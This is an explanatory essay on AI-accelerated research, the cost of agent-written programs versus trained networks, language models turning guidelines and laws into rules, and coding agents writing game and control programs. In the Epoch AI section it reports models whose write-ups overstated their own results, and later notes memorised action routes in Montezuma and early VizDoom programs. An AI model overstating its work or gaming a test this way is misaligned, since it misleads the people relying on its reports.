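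Writing 45 times as much code doesn't mean making 45 times as much progress, because coding is only part of researchers' work. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only that half. Even if coding became instantaneous, they would finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR has analyzed Anthropic's output with a model of this kind. A commenter on his analysis points out that if each project needed as much code as before, the amount of code couldn't more than double either. It rose far more than that, so Anthropic must be using much more code for each result, perhaps because people now test ideas they would once have dropped.

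METR's own estimate of progress at Anthropic is much lower than 45. The Rundown AI reports that METR found the company improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. That is still a big effect for a whole company. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

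### The price of a finished task

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives just over $600 for mid-August. Some researchers now use as much as $23,000 a day.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 for an agent's workday, or a little over $50 an hour. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, and OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models. But $50 an hour is about what many programmers earn, so if agent labor is cheap, it is mainly because an agent gets more done in an hour than a programmer does.

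The bill for a finished task also includes the failures. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours at $100 an hour, and the engineer will do it by hand if the agent fails. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves an average of 0.46 × $300 = $138. Delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's attempt, the instructions and the check together cost less than that. If the attempt costs $40, the engineer has $98 left, or just under an hour, to explain the task and check the answer. At a 79% success rate the limit would be $237, and at 25% it would be $75, which leaves about 20 minutes. (This counts a failed attempt as worthless, which is a little unfair to the agents, since a partly working program may save some time.)

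People still spend a lot of that time. OpenAI's September report says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment.

Better models reduce the human time needed, as METR found in a pilot study. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how much time either model saved compared with working without AI.

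### Known methods and new ones

The price of an engineer matters less if the job needs an idea that the engineer can't come up with. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so a manager who read only them would have been misled. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully match it.

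The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it gave agents a research task without internet access. The better models chose and ran their experiments more carefully, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

Results are more favorable on TasteVal, a test of eight open-ended AI research tasks (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The tested model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so a model can't score higher just by writing better code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

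The two results are compatible because Opus 5.5 is a different model, and because choosing the next experiment well is a different skill from inventing a new method. For explicit AI, skill at choosing experiments is often enough. A program that configures computers or plans a robot's route can combine known techniques, and most of the work is finding out which ones fit. Epoch AI's result matters more for jobs where existing knowledge is inadequate, such as judging chess positions better than a trained network.

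### When a program pays for itself

Over its lifetime, an AI system costs roughly

building + (cost per use × number of uses) + (cost per change × number of changes)

Suppose a manufacturer wants a system that checks customers' orders, as XCON did, and expects to change it 20 times. An explicit program and a trained network would do the job equally well. The prices in this table are invented for illustration. Those for building and changing the agent-written program include the cost of paying people to specify, review and test it.

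| | Building | Each change | Building plus 20 changes | Each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by people | $200,000 | $10,000 | $400,000 | $0.0001 |
| Program written by agents | $30,000 | $1,500 | $60,000 | $0.0001 |
| Trained network | $10,000 | $500 | $20,000 | $0.0021 |

Both programs save $0.002 per order compared with the network. The program written by people costs $380,000 more than the network to build and maintain, so it breaks even at 380,000 / 0.002 = 190 million orders. The program written by agents costs $40,000 more than the network and breaks even at 20 million. A company with 50 million orders would therefore have chosen the network before coding agents arrived, but would choose the agent-written program now.

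Upkeep can raise or lower the break-even point. With 100 changes instead of 20, the agent-written program breaks even at 60 million orders, because each change costs $1,000 more than retraining the network. But if a typical change means editing one line in a table, as with tax rates or product catalogs, and costs $200, then 100 changes make the program cheaper than the network from the first order. Changing a rule for recognizing palm trees takes more than a one-line edit.

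The rival might instead be a frontier language model that reads every order itself, which requires no training but costs much more per order. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives a price of $10 to $50 per million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so a 1,000-token order would cost between 1 and 5 cents. At 3 cents, and with only 20 changes, the agent-written program pays for itself after about 2 million orders. This is probably the easiest case for explicit code to win, because a company that already uses an expensive general model for a repetitive job can have the same model write the replacement program.

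All these figures apply only if the program and the network are equally accurate. If the program gets one more order in a thousand wrong than the network does, and each mistake costs $5, the extra mistakes add half a cent per order. That is more than the fifth of a cent the program saves, so the program would never break even.

### AI labor is computation too

An agent's labor is itself computation, although the table treats its price as independent. When computation gets cheaper, agents get cheaper, and so do training and running networks.

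Cheaper computation can make the agent-written program less competitive with the network, even though it lowers the cost of both. Suppose the price of computation halves. The network's costs are nearly all computation, so the cost of building it and making 20 changes falls from $20,000 to $10,000, and its cost per order falls to about a tenth of a cent. If computation is only a third of the cost of building and maintaining the program, and the rest is people's time, that cost falls from $60,000 to $50,000. The program still costs $40,000 more than the network to build and maintain, but it now saves only about a tenth of a cent per order, so it breaks even at 40 million orders instead of 20 million.

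Better agents have the opposite effect. If they need half as much computation and half as much human help to write and change the program, and everything else stays the same, the cost of building and maintaining it falls to $30,000. The program then breaks even at 5 million orders. So the effect of cheaper AI labor on hand-built AI depends on whether chips got cheaper or agents got more done with the same chips and less supervision.

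Even better agents would help with networks as well as hand-written rules. Participants in METR's pilot were using AI to speed up a network's training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. If agents halved the network's building and upkeep costs in the original table, the break-even point would rise from 20 million orders to 25 million. The skill that TasteVal measures also helps with both approaches, because well-chosen experiments save computation whether they test a rule or a training method.

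A company that spends computation on writing programs could use it for other work instead. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that computation will shift to other work when new controls limit one use.

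The choice between a program and a network therefore depends on how much each improves with the next dollar of computation. If another $1,000 of agent work would raise the program's accuracy by two points, and another $1,000 of training would raise the network's by one, the money should go to the program. Training may later become the better use of money, for example once the agents have handled the common cases and each new rule fixes only a few rare ones. A fair test would give both methods the same budget, including the agents' computation, and repeat the comparison at several budget sizes.

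## Language models as knowledge engineers

The hypothetical prices for the order-checking program included the cost of people's time to specify and review it. That time was a major expense in expert systems. Language models are trained on much of what specialists have published and can write code, so they could do a good part of the knowledge engineer's job.

The procedure is much like the one used to build MYCIN. The model draws facts and rules from a text, or from what it learned in training, and writes them in a formal language. Software then checks that the rules run and don't contradict each other. The model or a person tests the rules on sample cases and revises them where they give wrong answers.

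### From a guideline to a rule

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with cancer guidelines from NICE, which advises doctors in England and Wales. Under one guideline, doctors should consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or nausea.

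The model, Claude Opus 4.5, first listed the medical terms in the text. Next it defined how they relate to each other (a patient *has* a symptom, a doctor *considers* a scan). Then it combined these into a rule, which looks roughly like this:

```
consider(CT, urgent) if
    age >= 60
    and has(weight loss)
    and at least 1 of: has(back pain), has(nausea), ...
```

Each test for this rule is an invented patient with a known right answer. A 64-year-old with weight loss and back pain should get the scan. The same patient at 59 should not, and neither should a 64-year-old with weight loss alone. These three tests would show whether the age limit or the second symptom had been left out of the rule. They would detect a missing "urgent" only if they also checked how soon the scan should happen.

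Three clinicians compared each generated rule with the guideline and found that lost details of this kind were the most common error, while invented content was rare. For lung cancer, though, only about 55% of the translations were fully correct, and a simpler one-step prompt did about as well. The model consistently mishandled advice to do a scan before draining the bile duct, because it didn't represent the drainage as a separate action. Some guideline sentences contain no rule about patients, such as one about giving every region quick access to a type of scanner. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a similar system that discards such sentences, then turns the remaining recommendations into decision trees and the trees into Python functions.

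Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions from oncologists. The program made about 77% of the recommendations it should have made, and about 89% of those it did make were right. Most of the mistakes came from the model's reading of the patient description, not from the rules. Careful reading matters here because the rule language treats any fact that isn't listed as false. If a record doesn't mention jaundice, the program assumes that the patient doesn't have it. (The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so these tests say little about the rest.)

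### Facts from the model's memory

A model can also produce a knowledge base from what it learned in training. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) give a model a topic, such as Plato, and ask for related concepts and the relations between them. A script turns the answer into statements in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and removes duplicates. It then repeats the question for each new concept, down to a chosen depth. The model's explanations stay in the file as comments so an expert can check and correct the statements.

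The researchers tried 25 well-known topics in history, literature and philosophy, and checked ten random lines from each. Two of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 250 lines were wrong, as was one of GPT-4.1's. In an automatic check of 76 statements against Wikidata, a public database of facts, 36 matched the database and 26 seemed to contradict it, but 24 of those 26 were correct. The search had found the wrong entry, such as a 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play, so even simple facts still took human work to verify.

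Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that a language model can produce 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50, and 750,000 in about 30 hours for $325. Cyc's staff spent decades on 24.5 million rules. But most of the model's facts record who wrote what, such as that Plato wrote the *Republic*, or which ideas are related, and they don't specify what a program should do. At the error rates in the sample, 750,000 facts would include 3,000 to 6,000 mistakes, and the rate could well be higher for obscure concepts.

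The experiment measured whether the statements were true, but not whether important ones were missing. MYCIN failed the cholera patient because it lacked the relevant knowledge, and checking the statements a system already contains can't reveal that kind of gap.

### Whether human labeling was the obstacle

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, makes a broader claim about formal grammars, which convert sentences into logic. The paper argues that their representations were sound, and that they lost to statistical methods because people had to write every rule and label every example by hand. Language models can now do that labeling. The same labor explanation appears in the dispute over chess engines.

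In Coppola's system, a language model resolves a sentence's ambiguities, such as who has the telescope in "She saw the man with the telescope", and a grammar then converts the sentence into logic the same way every time. Once the ambiguities were resolved, the grammar got all 33 test sentences right. The models were right 95% of the time about what a phrase like "with the telescope" modifies. But when they had to produce a sentence's whole grammatical structure themselves, they linked only 12.4% of the words correctly.

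These results support the division of labor, but 33 sentences are far too few to show that the grammar could handle newspaper text. Coppola also developed the grammar and its tests together, fixing the grammar whenever a test failed. The system gives a rule a weight of 0.99 if it contains "always", 0.9 for "usually" and 0.5 for "sometimes". These weights closely resemble MYCIN's certainty factors, and even with cheap labeling, somebody still has to decide whether they are right.

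### Checking legal rules against real decisions

Law looks like an ideal subject because it is already written down and much of it consists of conditions and exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces the idea of encoding law as a program back to 1986, when a team wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program by hand. Language models now write the code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did well at translating the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares machine-written versions of Dutch planning rules with handwritten ones, partly by running both on cases.

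In such comparisons, the person who made the reference version may have misread the law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared the rules with an independent source, the annual reports of listed South Korean companies. Companies state in these reports whether they qualify for the tax and other benefits that South Korea gives small and medium-sized firms, which provided 10,901 yearly records.

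Bae, who has no legal training, wrote one version of the rules by hand and had language models write others. With the relevant provisions in its prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's version in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. The handwritten version did no better, at 89.1%. So the model's near-perfect score mostly showed that it had reproduced one person's reading of the law, gaps included. (With no legal text at all, the model's rules still agreed with the companies 86.6% of the time.)

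The companies assess themselves, so they may be wrong in some of these cases. But in a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third appeared to stem from tests of a firm's independence from larger groups, which the handwritten rules left out, and about another quarter from events before the records began.

The law itself is unclear in one place. A 2014 change let some firms that were too big for the new limits keep their status until March 2018. Another sentence excluded them from a separate provision that gives growing companies three extra years. The exclusion could mean that they lose the extra years for good, or only that they can't start them before March 2018. Bae found no court or ministry decision on which is right. In the 189 cases where it matters, the companies' statements fit the stricter reading 130 times. A model can encode either reading in seconds, but choosing between them is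 a legal judgment.

Some standards can't be encoded at all. German hospitals need to perform a minimum number of certain procedures, but insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the procedure rose from 34% to 64%, a change that a rule with a fixed threshold can't reproduce.

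### What experts never wrote down

Guidelines and statutes are easy to formalize because people have already decided what they should contain. Knowledge that experts have never stated still has to come from the experts, though a language model can now be used to interview them. In *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 processes a specialist's data and generates questions about its origins, quality and oddities. Eight experts from four fields tried it in pairs. In each pair, one answered questions for 45 minutes and the other judged the resulting notes, generally favorably. In *Elenchus* (2026), the expert argues with a model in plain language, and the system builds a formal knowledge base from the argument without a knowledge engineer.

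Interviews capture only what experts can put into words, but a good interviewer can draw out more. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared 20 explanations from conversations between a fiction expert and a human interviewer with 20 that the expert wrote alone. Language-model judges rated the conversations 4.80 on average for natural reasoning and the solo explanations 1.30, although the solo ones packed in more information. The researchers themselves served as the expert and the interviewer, and their aim was to produce text for training models rather than to write rules.

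In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o records of how expert and novice math tutors had replied to children's mistakes. They asked it to infer the steps that the experts seemed to follow, using these records instead of interviews. They then had 456 people with no math tutoring experience reply to similar mistakes. One group got the inferred steps as guidance, another got steps that expert tutors had described in interviews, and a third got none. The inferred steps brought participants' scores closer to the experts' than the steps from interviews did.

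This is the best evidence so far that a model can recover know-how that experts fail to express, but the inferred steps mainly captured how experts phrase their replies, which may be easier to recover than how they diagnose a mistake. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though the researchers checked its scores against ratings by experienced tutors. The steps are written as advice for a person, and turning them into conditions that a program can test would be a separate job that may not always be possible. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes a project whose team interviewed a data visualization expert, wrote the clear-cut rules as Python, and left matters of judgment as written guidance for a language model.

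So the knowledge acquisition bottleneck has narrowed to knowledge nobody has stated, but specialists now also have to check what the model wrote. At five minutes per rule, a specialist would need about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to check a rule base the size of XCON's, which had 6,200 rules. Having three specialists check every rule, as Gupta and colleagues did, would triple the hours. Checking is still far less work than writing the rules, but it requires the same scarce specialists.

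### When the model could just answer

A model that knows enough medicine to write treatment rules could also be asked about each patient directly. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted rules from published guidelines, and the researchers reviewed the drafts. In the rule-based system, a small language model read each patient's record and filled in a structured form, the rules determined the treatment path, and the small model wrote up the answer.

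On a test built from 440 guidelines, this system reached the reference conclusion 96% of the time with one of the small models. The best method in which the same model applied the guideline itself scored 84%. On lung cancer cases, the rules and the small model received identical patient information. The rules picked the same treatment scenario as the clinician's plan in 80% of cases, while the small model did so in at most 60%, even with the guideline's criteria in its prompt.

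But rules can't make up for bad input. In a test where the system also had to work out how advanced the cancer was, the small model extracted the evidence and rules computed the stage. Agreement was 67%. It fell to 25% when the researchers replaced the structured form with a free-text summary and the model's guess at the stage, although the rules for choosing a treatment path hadn't changed. These models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results don't show that rules would beat Astra if Astra read the guideline itself.

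Accuracy may therefore be the weakest reason to build a rule base when a frontier model is available. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis builds rule-based eligibility systems, found that GPT-5.4 matched their system on all 20 cases in a difficult insurance test. Repeatability is their stronger argument. On an earlier set of insurance cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the prompt was the same and no version change had been announced. An insurer that had approved the model in March would have been using a different one in April without knowing it.

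A fixed set of rules always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model may not write the same rules each time. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's output varied even with its randomness settings fixed. People therefore have to approve one version and keep it, and any mistake in that version recurs in every similar case. In the Korean study, starting the three extra years one report later would have made the rules conflict with about 200 more company records.

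Rules also help when an office must give reasons for a decision. A rule-based program can list the exact conditions that led to a refusal, whereas a language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. The program's list can be wrong if it started from wrong facts, but an applicant can challenge those too, for example by pointing out an incorrect date of birth.

The saving in running costs depends on who supplies the facts. When the facts are entered on a form, Simpson and colleagues' system reportedly takes less than a millisecond per decision and costs almost nothing to run. If a language model has to extract them from a doctor's notes, every case still requires paid computation. Lu and colleagues' system made about two model calls per patient, compared with about 20 for teams of cooperating models and one for asking a model once.

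A rule base is therefore most worthwhile for an organization like a benefits office, which applies a published procedure to thousands of people, gets most of its facts from forms and has to justify its refusals. A clinic with a few hundred unusual patients a year would probably do better to have a specialist check the model's answers directly, because checking the rules would take longer and they wouldn't cover the hardest cases.

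## Coding agents that write game and control programs without training a network

*Learning Beyond Gradients*, the May 2026 essay by Jiayi Weng that introduced the term "heuristic learning", describes coding agents that write rules for dozens of games and simulated bodies, trying them out to find ones that work. Someone programming a simulated four-legged robot to run has to work this way because there is no published procedure to turn into rules, as there is for a benefits office.

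Weng claims that many hand-written rules were too expensive to maintain, not too weak. A person adds a rule to fix one case, the rule breaks another, and the next rule patches that, until nobody dares delete anything. Weng compares this work to spinning thread by hand, which one person can do but which doesn't scale. A coding agent can study the failures, rewrite the rules and rerun the old cases after every change. This is the labor explanation again, but it emphasizes maintaining rules instead of writing them.

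### The loop

Weng first asked Codex, running on GPT-5.4, simply to write a strategy for Breakout. The result was mediocre, and a low score doesn't reveal whether a program misread the screen, pressed the wrong buttons or had a bad plan. Weng then asked for a whole cycle of work:

1. Try each action and look at what the game returns.
2. Write code that finds the important objects.
3. Write the policy.
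4. Play full games and record every score.
5. Watch replays to find out what went wrong.
6. Edit the code.
7. Simplify it, and retest to make sure the score hasn't dropped.

Codex then repeats the later steps, improving the policy along with the object detectors, tests, replays and notes on failed ideas. Weng calls all of these together a heuristic system. Training a network on a new task can destroy its skill at an old one, because both skills depend on the same weights. Editing a program can also destroy an old skill, but rerunning a saved test can reveal the loss.

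### Breakout, from 99 to 864 points

Codex started by finding the paddle, ball and bricks by color, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for the ones that tracked their positions. It also worked out which actions moved the paddle right and left. This took about 9,500 steps. The first program scored 99, and a revised one scored 387.

In the 387-point program, the ball got stuck in a loop. Codex found the loop in the replay, whereas a person might have kept working on the program's accuracy. To break the loop, the program aimed to the side of the landing point after 1,024 steps without a reward. It aimed 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side in turn, switching every 256 steps. The score rose to 507.

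Codex next changed how the program handled fast, low balls. Once a falling ball was level with the paddle, the program stopped computing a landing point and moved the paddle toward where the ball would be in six steps. If the ball moved 4 pixels sideways per step, the target was 24 pixels ahead of the ball, and the paddle overshot. Codex reduced the prediction to three steps for fast balls, and the score rose to 839.

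Many of Codex's next ideas did nothing. The remaining trouble came from its own loop-breaking rule, because aiming to one side pulled the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks were left. Once the program had cleared the first wall of bricks, at 432 points, Codex made it shrink the sideways offset as the ball approached:

offset used = full offset × min(1, steps until the ball arrives / 8)

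With four steps to go, a 12-pixel offset became 6 pixels. Codex also added a 2-pixel correction for the delay between choosing an action and seeing the paddle move. The program then scored the maximum of 864 in all three games.

In this last repair, a rule that fixed one failure had caused another, which is the kind of problem that made rule bases expensive. Codex found the conflict and resolved it without losing the earlier gains, as Weng's thesis predicts. But nobody timed a human engineer on the same job, so it's unclear how much labor Codex saved.

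Codex later adapted the program to work from the screen alone, and the new version scored 864 again after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns against treating 14,504 steps as the amount of play needed to learn Breakout from scratch, because the strategy came from the earlier version.

### A gait with planning on top

Ant is a simulated four-legged body with eight joints, which earns reward mainly for moving forward. Weng ruled out neural networks but suggested no method. Codex made each joint follow a wave, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart. In simplified form:

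target angle = middle angle + swing × sin(phase)

The program moved each joint toward its target angle with a proportional controller, the kind that Gemini wrote for robot arms. This rhythmic gait scored an average of 2,291 over five random starts. Steering corrections and more detailed waves raised the score to 3,162. A broad search for better settings then did not reliably improve it.

Codex then added short-horizon planning. Before each move, the program generates dozens of small variations on the gait for the next several steps and tries them in a copy of the simulator. It carries out only the first move of the best variation, then plans again from the result. The best game scored 6,146, and a five-game rerun averaged 6,006, which Weng puts in the range of common reinforcement learning results. A similar mix of gait and planning averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

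The total of 106,300 environment steps logged for Ant excludes the steps simulated for planning. One version simulated 48 variations, each eight steps long, before every real move. Over five games of 1,000 moves, that comes to about 1.9 million simulated steps, but only 5,000 steps were added to the log for those games. The standard networks in such comparisons don't test their moves in a perfect copy of the world before making them. A real robot could do this only if its builders had an accurate model of its body and surroundings.

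### All 57 Atari games

Weng ran the same procedure on a standard set of 57 Atari games to see whether Breakout was a lucky choice. Codex made six attempts at each game, three using the screen and three using the console's memory, for 342 runs in total. Every run had the same instructions and no human help. The instructions banned neural networks and reading the games' source code, and required Codex to count every step it spent on experiments.

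Atari scores use very different scales, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalized score:

(player's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. Weng compared the median score across games with published results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Median at about 1 million steps | Median at about 10 million steps |
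|---|---|---|
| Codex programs using the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex programs using memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines version | below 0.26 | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL version | below 0.26 | 0.92 |

The programs were well ahead early on, but the networks had overtaken them by 10 million steps. With the better input chosen for each game, Codex's median score is 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. Using its best single run in each game raises the median to 1.18, but choosing the best of six runs after seeing the scores inflates any method's result. Zhang and colleagues later used a stricter procedure that withheld the final test results from the agent.

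Results also varied widely between games, which the medians don't show. The programs did relatively well at Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, while PPO was much stronger at Video Pinball, Road Runner and Atlantis.

Counting only steps in the game leaves out Codex's computation and what GPT-5.4 already knew. An untrained network has to learn that Breakout contains a ball, whereas GPT-5.4 had presumably read about the game many times.

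The approach had a different weakness in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of well-timed moves to reach a key. One run scored 400 points, but its program essentially played back 86 fixed bursts of button presses. It didn't react to the screen, so it would not have adjusted if the player had reached a ladder slightly late. This could work because the game started the same way each time and always responded the same way to the same moves. Some Atari tests repeat the player's last move at random to defeat such memorized routes, but Weng's settings turned this off. Weng concludes that simple if-then policies are the wrong form for such games, which need reusable groups of moves, search, and ways to recover from a mistake.

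Early versions of Codex's program for VizDoom, a first-person shooter, also relied partly on memorization, using the game's map and separate branches for particular test games. The final version uses neither. It finds enemies, supplies and doorways by their color and brightness on the screen, which works because the game draws its objects in much the same way every time.

Since Weng sees no way to solve ImageNet in plain code, the essay proposes a mixed system for robots. Small networks would recognize objects, code would handle safety limits and error recovery, and a language model would keep revising the code. Engineers would periodically retrain the networks on data the code had collected and filtered.

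### Fluids, with equal simulation budgets

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between coding agents and trained networks. Active flow control means using jets, heaters or moving walls to steer a fluid, for example to reduce drag. Simulating fluids takes a lot of computation, so saving simulation steps matters more here than in Atari. On 13 simulated tasks, the agents got the same sensor readings, controls and number of simulation steps as the networks. The agents could not use neural networks, hidden simulator data or, as Weng's Ant program had, a copy of the simulator to look ahead.

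Across 13 tasks, the best agent-written program for each task beat the best network from three reinforcement learning algorithms on eight, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the network.

Codex used about $12 worth of AI per task. The choice of agent mattered a great deal, since Codex's programs scored more than twice as high on average as Gemini 3 Pro's on a group of seven tasks. (OpenAI, which makes Codex, supported the experiments.)

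The resulting programs can be easy to read. One controls five jets that smooth out waves in a thin film of liquid running down a surface. It measures the flow just upstream of each jet and reduces the readings to a few numbers, such as their average, slope and curvature. It then waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to arrive. When the researchers switched to ten jets, Codex kept this design and changed only a few constants, including the delay, which fell to eight steps. After about 500 more practice episodes, the revised program beat the best network on that task too.

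Some of the other programs are explicit but not very informative. The one for mixing a fluid performs one stirring action for 42 steps, another for the next 42, and the first again until the end. It ignores the sensors, so it couldn't respond if the fluid behaved differently. The Montezuma route has a similar limitation. Another program controls jets on a cylinder by multiplying each sensor reading by a fitted weight and adding the results, which is what a single unit in a neural network does.

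The cylinder program scored slightly below the best network in the standard test of 80 steps. In a longer test of 400 steps, the PPO network became unstable, but the program and a network trained with a different algorithm did not. The program did badly on a harder version of the flow until Codex revised it. Codex wrote worse programs when it had data from the entire simulated flow instead of a limited set of sensors, perhaps because it had too many possible rules to search through.

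### Programs that replace a language model

A company may want to use a program to replace a language model instead of a small trained network. General-purpose language models can play many games without special training, but they sometimes break the rules. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write code that checks its moves and asks it to try again after an illegal one. In a peg-jumping puzzle, this raised the share of legal moves from 68% to 98%. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for 16 single-player games, so that no language model was needed during play. A program that made an illegal move scored 0. Otherwise it scored

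0.5 + 0.5*r*

where *r* is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The system kept several versions of each program and chose which to revise next, usually favoring high scorers but sometimes trying a less proven design. This went on for up to 256 rounds.

The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a much stronger model that reasoned at length before each move. But GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and they tied in eight. The programs' lead depends on the peg-jumping puzzle, in which GPT-5.2-High made many illegal moves and scored 0.429. Without that game, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. It also played each game only five times, so the result is best treated as a draw.

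A draw is still impressive, since the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640 and running the programs cost almost nothing. Writing the programs took many calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that is a one-time expense.

The Minesweeper program, for example, mostly reasons from the numbered clues. If one clue implies exactly one mine among squares A and B, and another implies exactly one among A, B and C, then C must be safe. When no square is certain, the program estimates the risk of each and picks the lowest. Part of that estimate assumes the board has 10 mines, a standard number, which would make the estimate less reliable on a board with 40. A reader can find this assumption in a code comment, but tests on 10-mine boards would not reveal it.

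Lou and colleagues tried complete programs only on single-player games, because playing against an opponent often requires search during the game. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs for 12 competitive games, and their programs placed first against archived human-written programs in six, mostly those with simpler rules.

### How much an agent can maintain

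Weng suggests that agents might struggle with more complicated programs because of "coupling complexity", the number of interdependent rules, states, tests, feedback signals and past decisions that an agent has to consider when it makes a change. For Codex's last Breakout repair, these included the landing point, the loop-breaking offset, the score and the paddle's delay.

Good organization can reduce this burden. If ten rules can all affect each other, there are 45 pairs to consider. Separating them into two groups of five that share only one number leaves 20 pairs within the groups, plus the shared number. Tests also help, because an agent can run them instead of working out every consequence of an edit.

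Weng expects stronger models, better memory and clearer feedback to let agents handle more coupling complexity. But a program that only grows will eventually exceed any agent's limit, so the agent must also keep merging old patches into simpler rules. These are hypotheses, and Weng offers no way to measure coupling complexity, so people could blame it for any failure after the fact.

The game experiments hardly test the maintenance thesis, because the rules of Breakout never change, while XCON's rules needed constant revision. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to XCON's situation by having agents write ordinary software and then extend it as the requirements changed. It tested 15 models on 36 problems with three to eight stages each. No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test, and the best, using GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the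 stages.

The code also got harder to work with. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated, and the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. But these agents never saw the test results, whereas Codex could watch a replay of every ball it missed. If Weng is right that clear feedback helps agents, they should be better at maintaining a game program than these results suggest.

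Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had agents work on existing software in which either a person or an agent had written one part. The agents' success rate was usually lower when an agent had written that part, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although in a few comparisons it was equal or higher. Standard measures of a program's complexity mostly failed to explain the difference, and small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better. This supports Weng's view that the difficulty lies in how the parts of a program depend on each other, but it counts against the claim that agents make upkeep cheap. The models in the study were from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, an agent that maintained a set of rules for years would spend nearly all its time building on code that agents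 had written.

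## Agent-written programs tested against trained networks, human programmers and changed conditions

Weng compared Codex's Atari programs with published scores for networks that other people had trained. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained most of the comparison networks themselves. They let a coding agent read the source code of each simulated task.

The 16 tasks came in four groups of four: StarCraft battles between small armies, exercises in which several agents must coordinate, grid-world puzzles from the MiniGrid collection, and control of a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, had up to 1,600 practice games per task and did each task three times from scratch. The networks trained for about 2 million steps in StarCraft and up to 10 million on the other tasks.

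### Fifteen wins out of 16

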